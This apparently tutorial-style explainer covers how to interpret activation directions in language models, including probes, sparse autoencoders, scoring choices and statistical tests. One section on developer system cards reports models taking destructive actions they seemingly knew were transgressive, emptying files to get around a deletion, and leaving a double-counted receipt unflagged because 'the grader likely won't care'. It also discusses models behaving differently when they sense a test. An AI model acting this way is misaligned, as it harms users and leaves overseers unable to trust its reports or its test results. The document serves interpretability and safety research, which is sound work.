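# What it shows when one input activates a direction in a model more than another

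## Directions, activations and the claims made from them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe what goes on inside such networks, and they often find that a direction in the model activates more strongly on one input than on another. The direction may have a name, such as "fear" or "being tested", or be unnamed. What this finding shows depends on where the direction came from and what the researchers claim from it.

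### From text to activation vectors

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks each token up in a table and gets back a list of numbers, typically several thousand of them. That list is the token's first activation vector, and the model then revises it layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the revision as

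$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The term $f_i^l$ comes from the feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add to the vector and neither overwrites it, so a vector late in the model is a running total of everything the layers have written at that position. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token.

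An input has one activation vector for each token at each layer. A complaint of 40 tokens, in a model with 30 layers, produces 1,200 of them. The vector at the last token can hold information about the whole complaint, but the vector at the first token cannot, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Anyone who reports a single number for a text has therefore chosen a layer and a way of combining tokens. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, takes one layer at a time and averages over the tokens. Turner, Jermyn and Batson, in Anthropic's research notes *Circuits Updates* (2024), counted a hit if the feature was active anywhere in a snippet of 128 tokens.

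### Scoring an input along a direction

A direction is a fixed vector with as many entries as the activation vectors have. To score an input along it, one multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, an operation called the dot product. With three entries instead of several thousand, take the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation vector (1, 3, 0):

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 + 0 \times 0 = 3.0$$

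This direction has length 1, so the score is the distance the activation vector extends along it. A second input, with the activation vector (1, 0, 5), scores only 0.6 even though its vector is longer, because most of that length lies in the third entry, where the direction has a zero. The score has no unit, and the calculation doesn't involve any concept.

The idea that a direction can mean something goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language systems assigned to single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from "king" and adding "woman" led to "queen". Chris Olah, writing in the same notes from Anthropic, describes the modern version in terms of two properties. When several features are present, their vectors add up, and when one feature is present more intensely, its vector gets longer. The second property would let a reader take a higher score as "more" of something.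 Both properties are hypotheses about how models work, and Olah says that he is not at all confident his definitions will last. Some concepts may also need several dimensions. For example, if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would suggest that the days lie along a continuous shape. Olah thinks that even then, one fixed property chosen in advance would correspond to a direction.

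### Where directions come from

The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means. A researcher collects two sets of texts, say angry complaints and calm ones, and averages the activation vectors in each. Suppose the angry average is (3, 5, 2) and the calm average is (0, 1, 2). Subtracting gives (3, 4, 0), and dividing by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), the direction used above. The third entry is zero because the two averages have the same value there. The direction includes every difference between the averages, whether or not it has to do with anger. If the angry complaints were also longer, and the model's activations reflect text length, then text length is part of the direction too.

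A probe also starts from labelled examples, but the researcher fits its weights so that the score separates the examples as well as possible. Logistic regression is the usual method. Klein writes the result as

$$s(h) = w^{\top} z(h) + b$$

where $z(h)$ is the activation vector after rescaling each entry to the range seen in training, $w$ is the fitted direction and $b$ is a constant. The constant shifts every score equally, so it cancels when one compares two inputs. Klein puts differences of means into the same formula and tests them alongside fitted probes, which is reasonable, since both end in one weighted sum.

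Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work without labelled examples. The motivation for them is superposition: models seem to encode more features than they have neurons, by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, and as a result a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is a separate small network that researchers train on the activation vectors of a finished model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, give its two steps as

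$$\mathbf{a} = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{W}_{enc} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{a}\mathbf{W}_{dec} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of scores $\mathbf{a}$, usually 16 to 128 times as long, and the decoder reconstructs an approximation of $\mathbf{x}$ from that list. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the sum of the scores, so the SAE learns to use few entries at a time. Each entry is called a latent, and its direction is the matching row of the decoder matrix $\mathbf{W}_{dec}$.

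A latent's score differs slightly from the dot product above. The encoder computes it using weights that need not equal the latent's direction, then applies $\sigma$, which in the basic design replaces negative values with zero. If a latent's encoder weights were (0.6, 0.8, 0) and its bias −2, the activation vector (1, 3, 0) would score 1.0, and (1, 0, 5) would score 0 instead of −1.4. Because negative values become zero, most latents score zero on most inputs.

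The methods also differ in when a direction gets its label. With a difference of means or a probe, the researcher chooses a concept and picks examples of it, so the direction has an intended label from the start. Rai and colleagues call this targeted study and contrast it with the open-ended study that SAEs allow. An SAE latent has only a number after training, and somebody labels it later, usually after reading the texts on which it scores highest. An intended label lets researchers check the scores against known answers, but it describes what the researcher was looking for, and the direction may also contain other things.

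Calling a direction a "feature" tends to imply that its meaning is known. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model encodes, so every feature is meaningful by definition. But people also use the word for any SAE latent, whether or not they understand what it represents. It is safer to use "feature" for the direction or latent as a unit of measurement and to treat its meaning as an open question.

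### Three claims from one pair of scores

In a made-up case, latent 20,417 in an SAE's dictionary has no label. It scores 1 on complaint A, about a parcel that came two days late, and 4 on complaint B, from a customer who has been charged twice and has written three times without an answer.

The most modest claim is that the score is higher on B than on A. To support it, a researcher needs to state the exact texts, the model, the layer, the SAE and the rule for combining token scores, so that anyone with the same materials can run the computation and get 4 and 1 again. The combining rule matters because it can change which text scores higher. A text whose four tokens score 0, 0, 0 and 8 scores higher than a text whose tokens all score 3 if the rule takes the maximum, but lower if it takes the average. Once these details are stated, there is little to dispute, since the claim covers only two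 texts and mentions no concept.

Suppose the researcher says instead that complaints like B reliably score higher than complaints like A. Two texts are too few to support this claim, and they don't settle what "like" means. B is about billing and A is about delivery, but B is also angrier, probably longer, and the third message in a series. The two scores fit each of these contrasts equally well. So the researcher has to pick one contrast, collect many new complaints on each side of it, and report how much the two sets of scores overlap. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen complaint from one side outscores a randomly chosen one from the other, with 0.5 meaning chance. If the AUROC for billing against delivery were near 1, the shop could use the latent to route its mail without knowing what the latent encodes.

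"The model represents more anger on B" is a semantic claim, because it names a concept and treats the score as an amount of it. Even a perfect AUROC does not establish such a claim. Klein's argument for this uses restaurant reviews in which the service is either good (1) or bad (0), and the food likewise. One score equals the service value, and a second, mixed score equals the service value plus half the food value. Under the mixed score, every review with good service gets at least 1 and every review with bad service gets at most 0.5, so both scores have an AUROC of 1 for service. But if two reviews praise the service equally and only the first praises the food, the mixed score is 1.5 for the first and 1 for the second. A reader who took the mixed score to measure service would conclude that the model represents better service in the first.

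Klein uses "nuisance" for a property, such as food quality, that moves the score but is not the target concept. Klein also found this problem in real service probes, trained on an open model with 7 billion parameters using reviews in which opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Among the probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. This setting was deliberately hard, and the effect shrinks when the training reviews break the correlation, but accuracy alone was not a reliable way to detect it.

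For the complaints, the researcher would therefore need texts that separate anger from what usually accompanies it, such as a calm report of a double charge and a furious report of a late parcel. If the score changes with the tone but not with the topic, anger is a better label than billing, though urgency and rudeness remain possible labels because they may change with the same edits. Klein holds that a probe has to pass such tests before one can believe its label, but that passing them does not prove the label right.

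People often forget that a comparison also depends on the low score. Turner, Jermyn and Batson, in the notes from Anthropic, distinguish specificity, the chance that the concept is present when the feature fires, from sensitivity, the chance that the feature fires when the concept is present. Suppose latent 20,417 responds only to hot, shouting anger. Its 4 on B would be good evidence of anger there, but we could conclude little from its 1 on A, because the customer with the late parcel might be angry in an icy, formal way that the latent misses. The claim "more anger on B" would then be unsupported. When they measured sensitivity for several SAE latents with well-known labels, they found that the labels did not describe the latents perfectly, and they saw some evidence that several latents together represent one broad topic. A low score on one of them could therefore mean that another latent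 was representing the topic instead.

The word "represents" is also ambiguous. It can refer to what a score tracks in the text or to what the model computes with the score. Klein tests the first and says that his tests do not show the second. Zhang and colleagues treat activation size as a first screening step, because a strong activation shows that something is present, but a later layer may cancel it before it affects the output. A researcher who uses the claim about complaint B to explain the model's reply, such as an unusually apologetic one, also has to change the activation and see whether the reply changes.

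### The same claims in developers' reports

Semantic claims now appear not only in research papers but also in system cards, which are the reports that AI developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a case very similar to that of latent 20,417. SAE latent 96697, labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", activated on words like "dishonest" while the model was proposing to empty some files as a way around deleting them. The computation shows only that the latent was active there, and the claim that the model represented guilt depends entirely on the label. Anthropic has also published readings from emotion vectors, including one named "afraid" that rises as the dose a user claims to have taken becomes more dangerous.

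Some claims go further than saying that a model represents something. Anthropic writes in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive". This is a strong conclusion to draw from internal readings. To assess it, a reader has to ask how the readings would have looked if the model had merely been processing text about rules and deletions.

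Investigators can also read activations with tools other than a single direction. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5, they used a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation vector in words and a second tries to rebuild the vector from the description. In one test, Opus 5 audited expenses from a prompt that did not mention grading. It counted one receipt twice and did not flag the overlap in its final answer. The descriptions of its activations at the relevant tokens included "the grader likely won't care". This description is still a machine-written label, although it looks much more informative than a score of 4 because it is a sentence. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, note that the training rewards accurate rebuilding and does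 not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they check their case studies with other methods.

Comparisons between models have also begun to rely on such readings. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through each transcript of a behavioural test, and a judge rates from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice. Mythos 5.2 reached 6 or higher on 43% of transcripts, against 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages compare groups of transcripts, and that comparison can be checked. Calling what they measure "evaluation awareness" is a further, semantic claim, and it is this claim that affects how much anyone trusts the safety results, since a model that behaves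 well because it has noticed the test may behave differently outside it. cheema complains that the card gives little or no estimate of how much noticing a test changes the model's behaviour. If the readings partly track how artificial a scenario looks, even when the model doesn't recognise it as a test, then a reader who discounts the safety results because of the 43% figure is partly correcting for awareness the model did not have.

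## What a comparison shows without any interpretation

Latent 20,417 scores 4 on complaint B and 1 on complaint A, and nobody knows what it encodes. The comparison can still be useful if both scores use the same model, layer, direction and normalisation, and the same token position or rule for combining tokens.

### What has to stay the same

The numbers in an activation vector mean little outside the model that produced them. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) multiplied the hidden vectors of trained networks by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse. The two changes cancel, so each network made the same predictions from different vectors. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, each vector's lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72, where 1 would mean identical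 lists. Cain used image classifiers, but separately trained language models have no obvious reason to share coordinates either. A score of 4 in one model therefore can't be compared with a score of 1 in another, even if both directions are labelled "anger".

The layer matters within a single model too. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes SAEs that each cover all the layers of a model. Over 10 million tokens, many latents were active at several layers, but on individual prompts a much larger share were active at only one. A latent that scores 0 at layer 12 may still be active at layer 20.

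Whether a direction separates two kinds of input can depend on the token position where it is measured. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes directions built from 16 pairs of prompts, each presenting the same task once as a test and once as ordinary use. At the last token, the directions for five of the six models separated the two framings best in the middle or later layers. The direction for the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, separated them only in the first few layers and was near chance after that, so the paper also reports an average over all prompt tokens for that model.

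In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared probe scores at two positions in a conversation. They built probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, and ran eight chat models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, through 100 conversations of ten turns each. At every turn they asked the model to rate itself from 0 to 9, for example on how happy it was right then. They took one probe reading as an average over the model's reply before the question, and a second at the token where its answer to the question starts. The ratings followed the second reading much more closely. A rise of one standard deviation (SD) in the probe score went with a rise in the rating of 0.09 to 0.33 SD for the second reading, depending on the concept, and 0.02 to 0.11 SD for the first.

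The question itself had changed the score. The score after the rating question differed by a median of 3.1 SD from the score at the token that starts a reply to an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply, which doesn't mention feelings, changed the score just as much. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that a numeric self-report is not a reliable measure of the state before the question. Measuring one conversation in the middle of a reply and another just after a question can therefore produce a large difference by itself. The turn number should also match, because the average scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell by 0.33 to 0.63 SD between the first turn and the tenth.

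### What a higher score implies

Call the direction $v$ and the two activation vectors $h_A$ and $h_B$. The difference between the scores is

$$v \cdot h_B - v \cdot h_A = v \cdot (h_B - h_A)$$

If B scores higher than A, their activation vectors differ, and part of the difference lies along $v$. The rest of the difference can be far larger without affecting the score. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, on three tasks, a direction fitted to separate true statements from false ones accounted for between 0.5% and 1% of the variance in the activations. The direction of greatest variance at right angles to it accounted for 28% to 36%. Two statements with equal scores on the truth direction can therefore have activation vectors that are far apart.

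Even without a label for the latent, comparing scores is enough for some jobs. A researcher can sort 10,000 complaints by their score on latent 20,417 and read some from the top, middle and bottom. The researcher can also use scores to choose cases for closer study, such as two complaints with nearly the same wording but very different scores. A monitoring system can flag a complaint whose score is far outside the usual range, so that a person can find out what is odd about it. However, a claim that one group of complaints generally scores higher than another needs enough complaints to rule out chance.

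*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) makes this kind of comparison using directions that have no intended meaning. The method searches for prompts that push a model's activations along a chosen direction, and one experiment used random vectors in the 5,120-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-12B. Each prompt's score was the number of standard deviations its activation was above the average for random prompts, which is a complete result even though the direction stands for no concept. Some random vectors were much easier to activate than others, so a sensible cutoff for an "unusual" score has to be based on scores for the same direction.

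### Rescaling, shifting and flipping a score

Suppose two inputs score 4 and 2. Subtracting the average score, say 1, from every score gives 3 and 1. The first score was twice the second and is now three times the second, although nothing in the model has changed. The difference between them is still 2, and the first input still ranks higher.

Multiplying every score by 10 preserves ratios but changes differences. Scores of 4 and 2 become 40 and 20, so the ratio is the same but the lead grows from 2 to 20. If a researcher is free both to add a constant to every score and to multiply every score by a positive number, only the order of the scores and the ratios of their differences stay the same. With scores of 2, 4 and 10, for example, the gap between the upper two remains three times the gap between the lower two.

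A correction can also rescale the scores nonlinearly, for example by taking the square root of each one. This preserves the order of the inputs, and therefore the AUROC, which depends only on order. However, it can reverse a comparison of averages. Scores of 0 and 9 have a higher average (4.5) than two scores of 4, but the averages of their square roots are 1.5 and 2.

| Statement about inputs A, B and C | Multiply by a positive number | Add a constant | Bend the scale, keeping order |
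|---|---|---|---|
| B scores higher than A | holds | holds | holds |
| B scores 2 more than A | changes | holds | can change |
| The gap from B to C is three times the gap from A to B | holds | holds | can change |
| B scores twice as high as A | holds | changes | can change |

"Twice as active" makes sense only if a score of zero means no activity, and for a dot product it usually doesn't. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) reports that in several models, activation vectors lean towards a shared direction whatever the text. The effect appeared at every layer of the GPT-2 models and was strong in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B, but much weaker in the Llama 2 models. This shared direction contributes to every raw score. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* corrects for it by subtracting the training set's average activation before scoring. This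 is reasonable, but zero then means the average for that training set, and a different training set would shift the zero point.

The zero point of an SAE latent's score depends on the encoder's bias. If latent 20,417 has a bias of −2, its scores of 4 on B and 1 on A come from dot products of 6 and 3, so the dot product on B is only twice the dot product on A, although the score is four times as high. The latent does add four times as much of its direction to the SAE's reconstruction on B as on A, but this doesn't show that the model itself has four times as much of anything on B.

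The size of a difference in standard deviations depends on which scores are used to calculate the standard deviation. Martorell and Bianchi's figure of 3.1 SD uses scores after ordinary messages. Scores after the rating question typically vary only a fifth as much, so the same displacement would be about five times as large if measured in their standard deviations.

Some directions also have an arbitrary sign. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a method that uses only activations can at best recover feature directions "up to permutation, sign, and scale". A strength of 3 along (0.6, 0.8, 0) gives the same vector as a strength of −3 along (−0.6, −0.8, 0), so activations alone give no reason to prefer either description. The direction of greatest variance in a dataset, for example, can point either way along a line, and the software returns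 one of the two. If it had returned the other, an input B that scores higher than A would have scored lower. The scores therefore show only which inputs lie towards the same end as B.

A difference of means has a definite sign because the researcher chooses which average to subtract from the other. Martorell and Bianchi reversed the scores for wellbeing and impulsivity so that higher scores would mean happier and more impulsive. In a basic sparse autoencoder, scores cannot be negative, so a researcher cannot reverse the signs of both the direction and its scores.

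### Dot product against cosine

Many researchers report a cosine instead of a dot product. The cosine is the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors:

$$\cos(v, h) = \frac{v \cdot h}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert}$$

It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the activation vector lines up with the direction, regardless of how long it is. The two measures can rank the same inputs differently. With the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1:

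| Activation vector | Dot product | Length | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 6) | 4.0 | 7.48 | 0.53 |
| (1, 3, 0) | 3.0 | 3.16 | 0.95 |

The first vector has the larger projection onto the direction, although most of its length lies in other directions. The second has a smaller projection but a higher cosine similarity, because it points almost exactly along the direction. Both rankings are correct, so anyone who writes that a direction is "more active" on one input has to state which measure they used.

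If a longer vector means a more intense feature, as in Olah's account of linear representations, then the dot product keeps information that the cosine discards. The cosine also falls when something unrelated gets stronger. Changing (1, 3, 0) to (1, 3, 6) leaves the dot product at 3.0 but lowers the cosine from 0.95 to 0.44. But most current language models rescale the vector before each block processes it, so the block's input depends more on the vector's proportions than on its length. That is a fair argument for using the cosine to study what later layers receive.

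Whether the cosine is a good measure of similarity is disputed. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed mathematically that the cosines between learned vectors can be arbitrary for some simple linear models. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to the training rather than the cosine. These models learn two sets of vectors, and stretching some dimensions of one set while shrinking the same dimensions of the other doesn't change the model's output. Requiring the vectors to have length 1 removes this freedom. Residual-stream vectors vary in length, so the defence doesn't directly cover them.

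The cosine has a fixed range, but the same value can mean different things in different models. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a cosine of 0.8 between two sentences corresponded to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one text-embedding model and 0.189 with another. The order of sentence pairs was much more reliable than the values.

### One very large coordinate

Both measures are sums over coordinates, so one very large coordinate can outweigh all the others. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that between one and five "rogue" coordinates out of 768 dominated cosine similarity in the later layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the last layer of XLNet, one coordinate averaged 180 while the others averaged close to zero. When they removed that layer's most dominant coordinate and recomputed the cosines, the new values explained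 less than 3% of the variance in the originals. But when they set individual coordinates to zero, the ones that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions.

More recent work calls these outliers massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once an outlier appears at a token, that token's activation vector keeps nearly the same direction across different inputs and later layers. Changing the architecture doesn't easily remove these outliers. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models that had a separate, protected channel for their answers, and the outlier reappeared in them at the first token of the text.

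A coordinate with the same value on every input adds the same amount to every dot product, so it cancels in the difference between two scores. It doesn't cancel in a cosine, because it also makes the vector longer. Even with dot products, it may not cancel after averaging over tokens. Suppose the first token scores 600 on every text and every other token scores 1. A text of 10 tokens then averages 60.9 and a text of 40 tokens averages about 16, only because their lengths differ. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this.

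It is worse when the large coordinate varies. Suppose that on one coordinate, happy texts average 2 higher than sad texts, with a variance of 1 within each group. A second coordinate is unrelated to happiness and has a variance of 10,000. With 20 texts in each group, the averages on the second coordinate can easily differ by 30 by accident. The difference of means is then (2, 30), which points almost entirely along the irrelevant coordinate. If happy texts in a new sample happen to average 20 lower on that coordinate, the gap between happy and sad scores is

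$$2 \times 2 + 30 \times (-20) = -596$$

and the happy texts score lower. (Dividing the direction by its length would shrink this number without changing its sign.) If one first divides each entry of the direction by the variance of its coordinate, the direction becomes (2, 0.003) and the gap becomes +3.94.

Martorell and Bianchi found this problem in real models. In the Gemma 3 models, one coordinate holds a large share of the activation variance. When they used the plain difference of means, the separation between opposite states, such as happy and sad, collapsed or changed sign across ranges of layers. The probe for interest in Qwen 2.5 7B also needed the correction, which divides by the variance. With this correction, all 32 of their directions (four concepts in eight models) separated the test texts with the correct sign, by 1.54 to 6.29 SD. These figures are somewhat inflated because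 they chose the layer for each probe using the same texts.

Unlike rescaling a finished score, normalising coordinates can change which input scores highest. *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations* (2024) compares the ranking of cosines before and after standardising every coordinate. For LLaMA2, the rank correlation was above 0.92 on three test sets, but only 0.65 on a fourth.

### Interference from overlapping directions

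Suppose now that the direction is exactly right, so that it matches a feature the model really uses. The score can still mislead, because a model with more features than dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the activation vector as a sum of feature directions $v_i$, each of length 1 and multiplied by its strength $a_i$. The score along feature $j$ is then

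$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \, (v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is interference from every other active feature, each contributing its strength times its overlap with $v_j$. Shi and colleagues add a third term for any part of the vector that the listed features don't account for.

Take two features, with overlaps of 1.0 and 0.3 with the direction. On one input their strengths are 2 and 0, and on another they are 1 and 5:

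$$1.0 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 0 = 2.0 \qquad\qquad 1.0 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 5 = 2.5$$

The second input scores higher even though it has half as much of the first feature. The formula also applies when the overlap is negative, in which case a strong second feature would lower the score and could hide the first.

One could correct for this if one knew the second feature's direction. If the first feature points along (1, 0) and the second along (0.3, 0.954), scoring with (1, −0.314) instead of (1, 0) still gives the first feature full weight but gives the second none, so the two inputs score 2 and 1. But the correction requires knowing which other features there are, and there are not enough dimensions to cancel every overlap at once.

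The expected interference depends on how many features are active together. Llama 3 8B has activation vectors with 4,096 entries and a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens, so suppose that such a model stored 128,000 features. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound for the total squared overlap, which implies that the typical overlap between two directions would be at least 0.015. If 100 other features were active at strength 1 and their contributions had random signs, they would typically move the score by about 0.15. This is small compared with a feature of strength 1, but it could easily reorder two inputs whose scores differ by 0.1.

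Related concepts can overlap far more than this. The cosines between the directions of Martorell and Bianchi's four probes ranged from −0.45 to 0.54, with a median absolute value of 0.26. These are overlaps between probes, and nobody knows the model's true features, but they make 0.3 a realistic value for the example. Unusual inputs need extra caution. Stevinson and colleagues argue that interference stays manageable on natural data because few features are active at once, but that an attacker can construct inputs that combine features in ways natural data never does. An artificial test scenario might accidentally create such combinations too.

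### Ties at zero

An SAE reduces interference by cutting off low values. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with three features whose directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is active, with strength 2, the activation's dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and replacing the negative values with zero recovers the strengths exactly.

This cutting also creates ties. If a latent has a bias of −2, dot products of 1.9 and −5 both give a score of 0, while dot products of 3 and 6 give scores of 1 and 4, even though the first pair is further apart. So two inputs that both score 0 aren't necessarily alike, even along the encoder's direction. Some SAEs give each latent a cutoff above zero and leave any value above it unchanged. With a cutoff of 2, values of 1.9 and 2.1 become scores of 0 and 2.1, so a difference of only 0.2 looks like the difference between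 absent and present.

Other ties come from the activation vector rather than the SAE. If all three features in the plane are equally active, their directions add up to zero. An input with none of the features has the same vector, so no readout of that vector can distinguish the two inputs.

A top-k rule can even reverse which of two inputs scores higher on a latent. SAEs with this rule keep only the $k$ highest values at each token and set the rest to zero, so a latent's score also depends on the other latents' values. Suppose $k$ is 2 and there are only three latents, with values of 5, 4 and 3 on input A and 2, 1 and 1.5 on input B. The third latent is set to 0 on A because it ranks last, but it keeps its 1.5 on B because it ranks second. It therefore scores higher on B, even though its original value was twice as large on A. The encoder computes these original values before the selection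 step, so a researcher can report them alongside the final scores whenever one of the two inputs scores zero.

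## Testing whether a difference is more than chance

Complaint B scored 4 on latent 20,417 and complaint A scored 1. To find out whether billing complaints generally score higher than delivery complaints, a researcher has to estimate how often chance alone would produce such a gap.

### A paired comparison

People write in different styles, and the latent may respond to style. Comparing two complaints from the same customer removes much of that variation. Suppose eight customers have each sent one complaint about a billing error and one about a late parcel:

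| Customer | Billing | Delivery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The average difference is 2 and the standard deviation of the differences is 1.5, so the effect size is 2 / 1.5, or about 1.3. Unlike a p-value, an effect size doesn't look stronger just because the researcher adds customers.

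A sign-flip permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce the observed average difference. If the topic had no effect, each customer's difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight differences have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations of signs, and the researcher computes the average for each. The average is 2 or more in three cases: the observed one, the one where all eight signs are positive, and the one where customer 2 has the negative difference instead of customer 4. It is −2 or less in another three. The p-value is therefore 6/256, or 0.023. This is the probability of an average difference at least this large, in either direction, if the topic had no effect, not the probability that the topic had no effect.

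The test also doesn't show why the scores differ. If these customers wrote longer messages about billing, a latent that responds to message length would pass the test.

### Counting texts instead of tokens

If each complaint has 40 tokens, the 16 complaints provide 640 token scores. These scores are not independent, because the tokens of one text share an author and a topic, and each activation vector carries information from earlier tokens. Treating them as independent would make the p-value far too small. A set of $m$ observations with correlation $\rho$ carries about as much information about an average as $m / (1 + (m-1)\rho)$ independent ones, according to a standard formula from survey statistics. For 40 tokens with a correlation of 0.5, that is just under 2. The safe approach is to reduce each text to one score before testing.

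Whole texts can depend on each other too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and every reply generated from it as one cluster. In one of its test sets, 195 identifiers corresponded to only 75 distinct prompts, so counting identifiers would have overstated the sample size by a factor of 2.6.

A cluster bootstrap gives error bars that allow for this. It draws individuals at random with replacement, keeps all the texts of everyone drawn, recomputes the result, and repeats this many times (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026). The correction is sometimes modest. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which ranks language models by the research ideas they propose, resampling whole groups of related comparisons widened the confidence intervals by 11% to 27% and left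 the ranking unchanged.

### Measuring overlap with the AUROC

The AUROC measures how well the latent would sort the shop's mail, which an average difference of 2 does not. It is the chance that a random billing complaint scores higher than a random delivery complaint, with a tie counting as half. The first three customers have billing scores of 4, 3 and 6 and delivery scores of 1, 2 and 4, which makes nine possible pairs. The billing score of 4 is higher than two of the delivery scores and ties with the third, the 3 is higher than two, and the 6 is higher than all three. The billing score is therefore higher in seven pairs and tied in one, so the AUROC is 7.5/9, or 0.83.

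With all eight customers, the AUROC is 52/64, or 0.81. This is lower than the share of customers whose billing complaint scored higher than their delivery complaint (7 of 8), because the AUROC also compares complaints from different people. Customer 6's delivery complaint scores 5, which is higher than the scores of five of the eight billing complaints. The AUROC is the relevant number for a mail router that handles one complaint at a time.

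### Searching through thousands of latents

So far, the researcher had picked latent 20,417 in advance. More often, people run the same test on every latent in the dictionary and report the ones that pass. In another, smaller dictionary of 16,000 latents, about 160 would pass a 1% threshold by chance if none were related to the contrast. If 40 latents do respond to the contrast and the test catches all of them, about 160 of the 200 that pass are false positives. The p-value of 0.023 from the eight customers would be much weaker evidence if it came from such a search, since about 375 of 16,000 unrelated latents would have a p-value at least that low.

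The strictest common correction, Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.01/16,000, or about 0.0000006. A sign-flip test cannot produce a p-value that small with fewer than 22 pairs, even if every difference has the same sign.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and keeps the longest list, starting from the smallest, whose largest p-value is low enough for the list's length. With a 10% limit, every p-value in a list of 200 latents must be at most 200 × 0.1 / 16,000 = 0.00125. Chance alone would put about 20 of the 16,000 latents below that value, which is 10% of 200.

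Choosing the best layer causes the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for the correctness of medical answers had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.77. With shuffled training labels, the average over all layers fell to 0.488, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. But the best layer for each model and writing style still averaged 0.56, and one reached 0.622. Reporting only the best layer would have suggested a weak signal even though the labels were meaningless.

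*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures how much choosing a layer on the test data inflates the best score in models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered that score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer no longer beat the output.

The clean solution is to choose the layer before looking at the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this by cross-validation within the training set. If the same data must be used to choose the layer and test the difference, the null distribution has to include the choice of layer. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) does this for one of its measures by shuffling the labels, recomputing the measure for every layer,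 and taking the maximum after each shuffle. A third option is to present best-layer results as optimistic upper bounds, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) does for its results on new domains.

### Knockoffs for SAE latents

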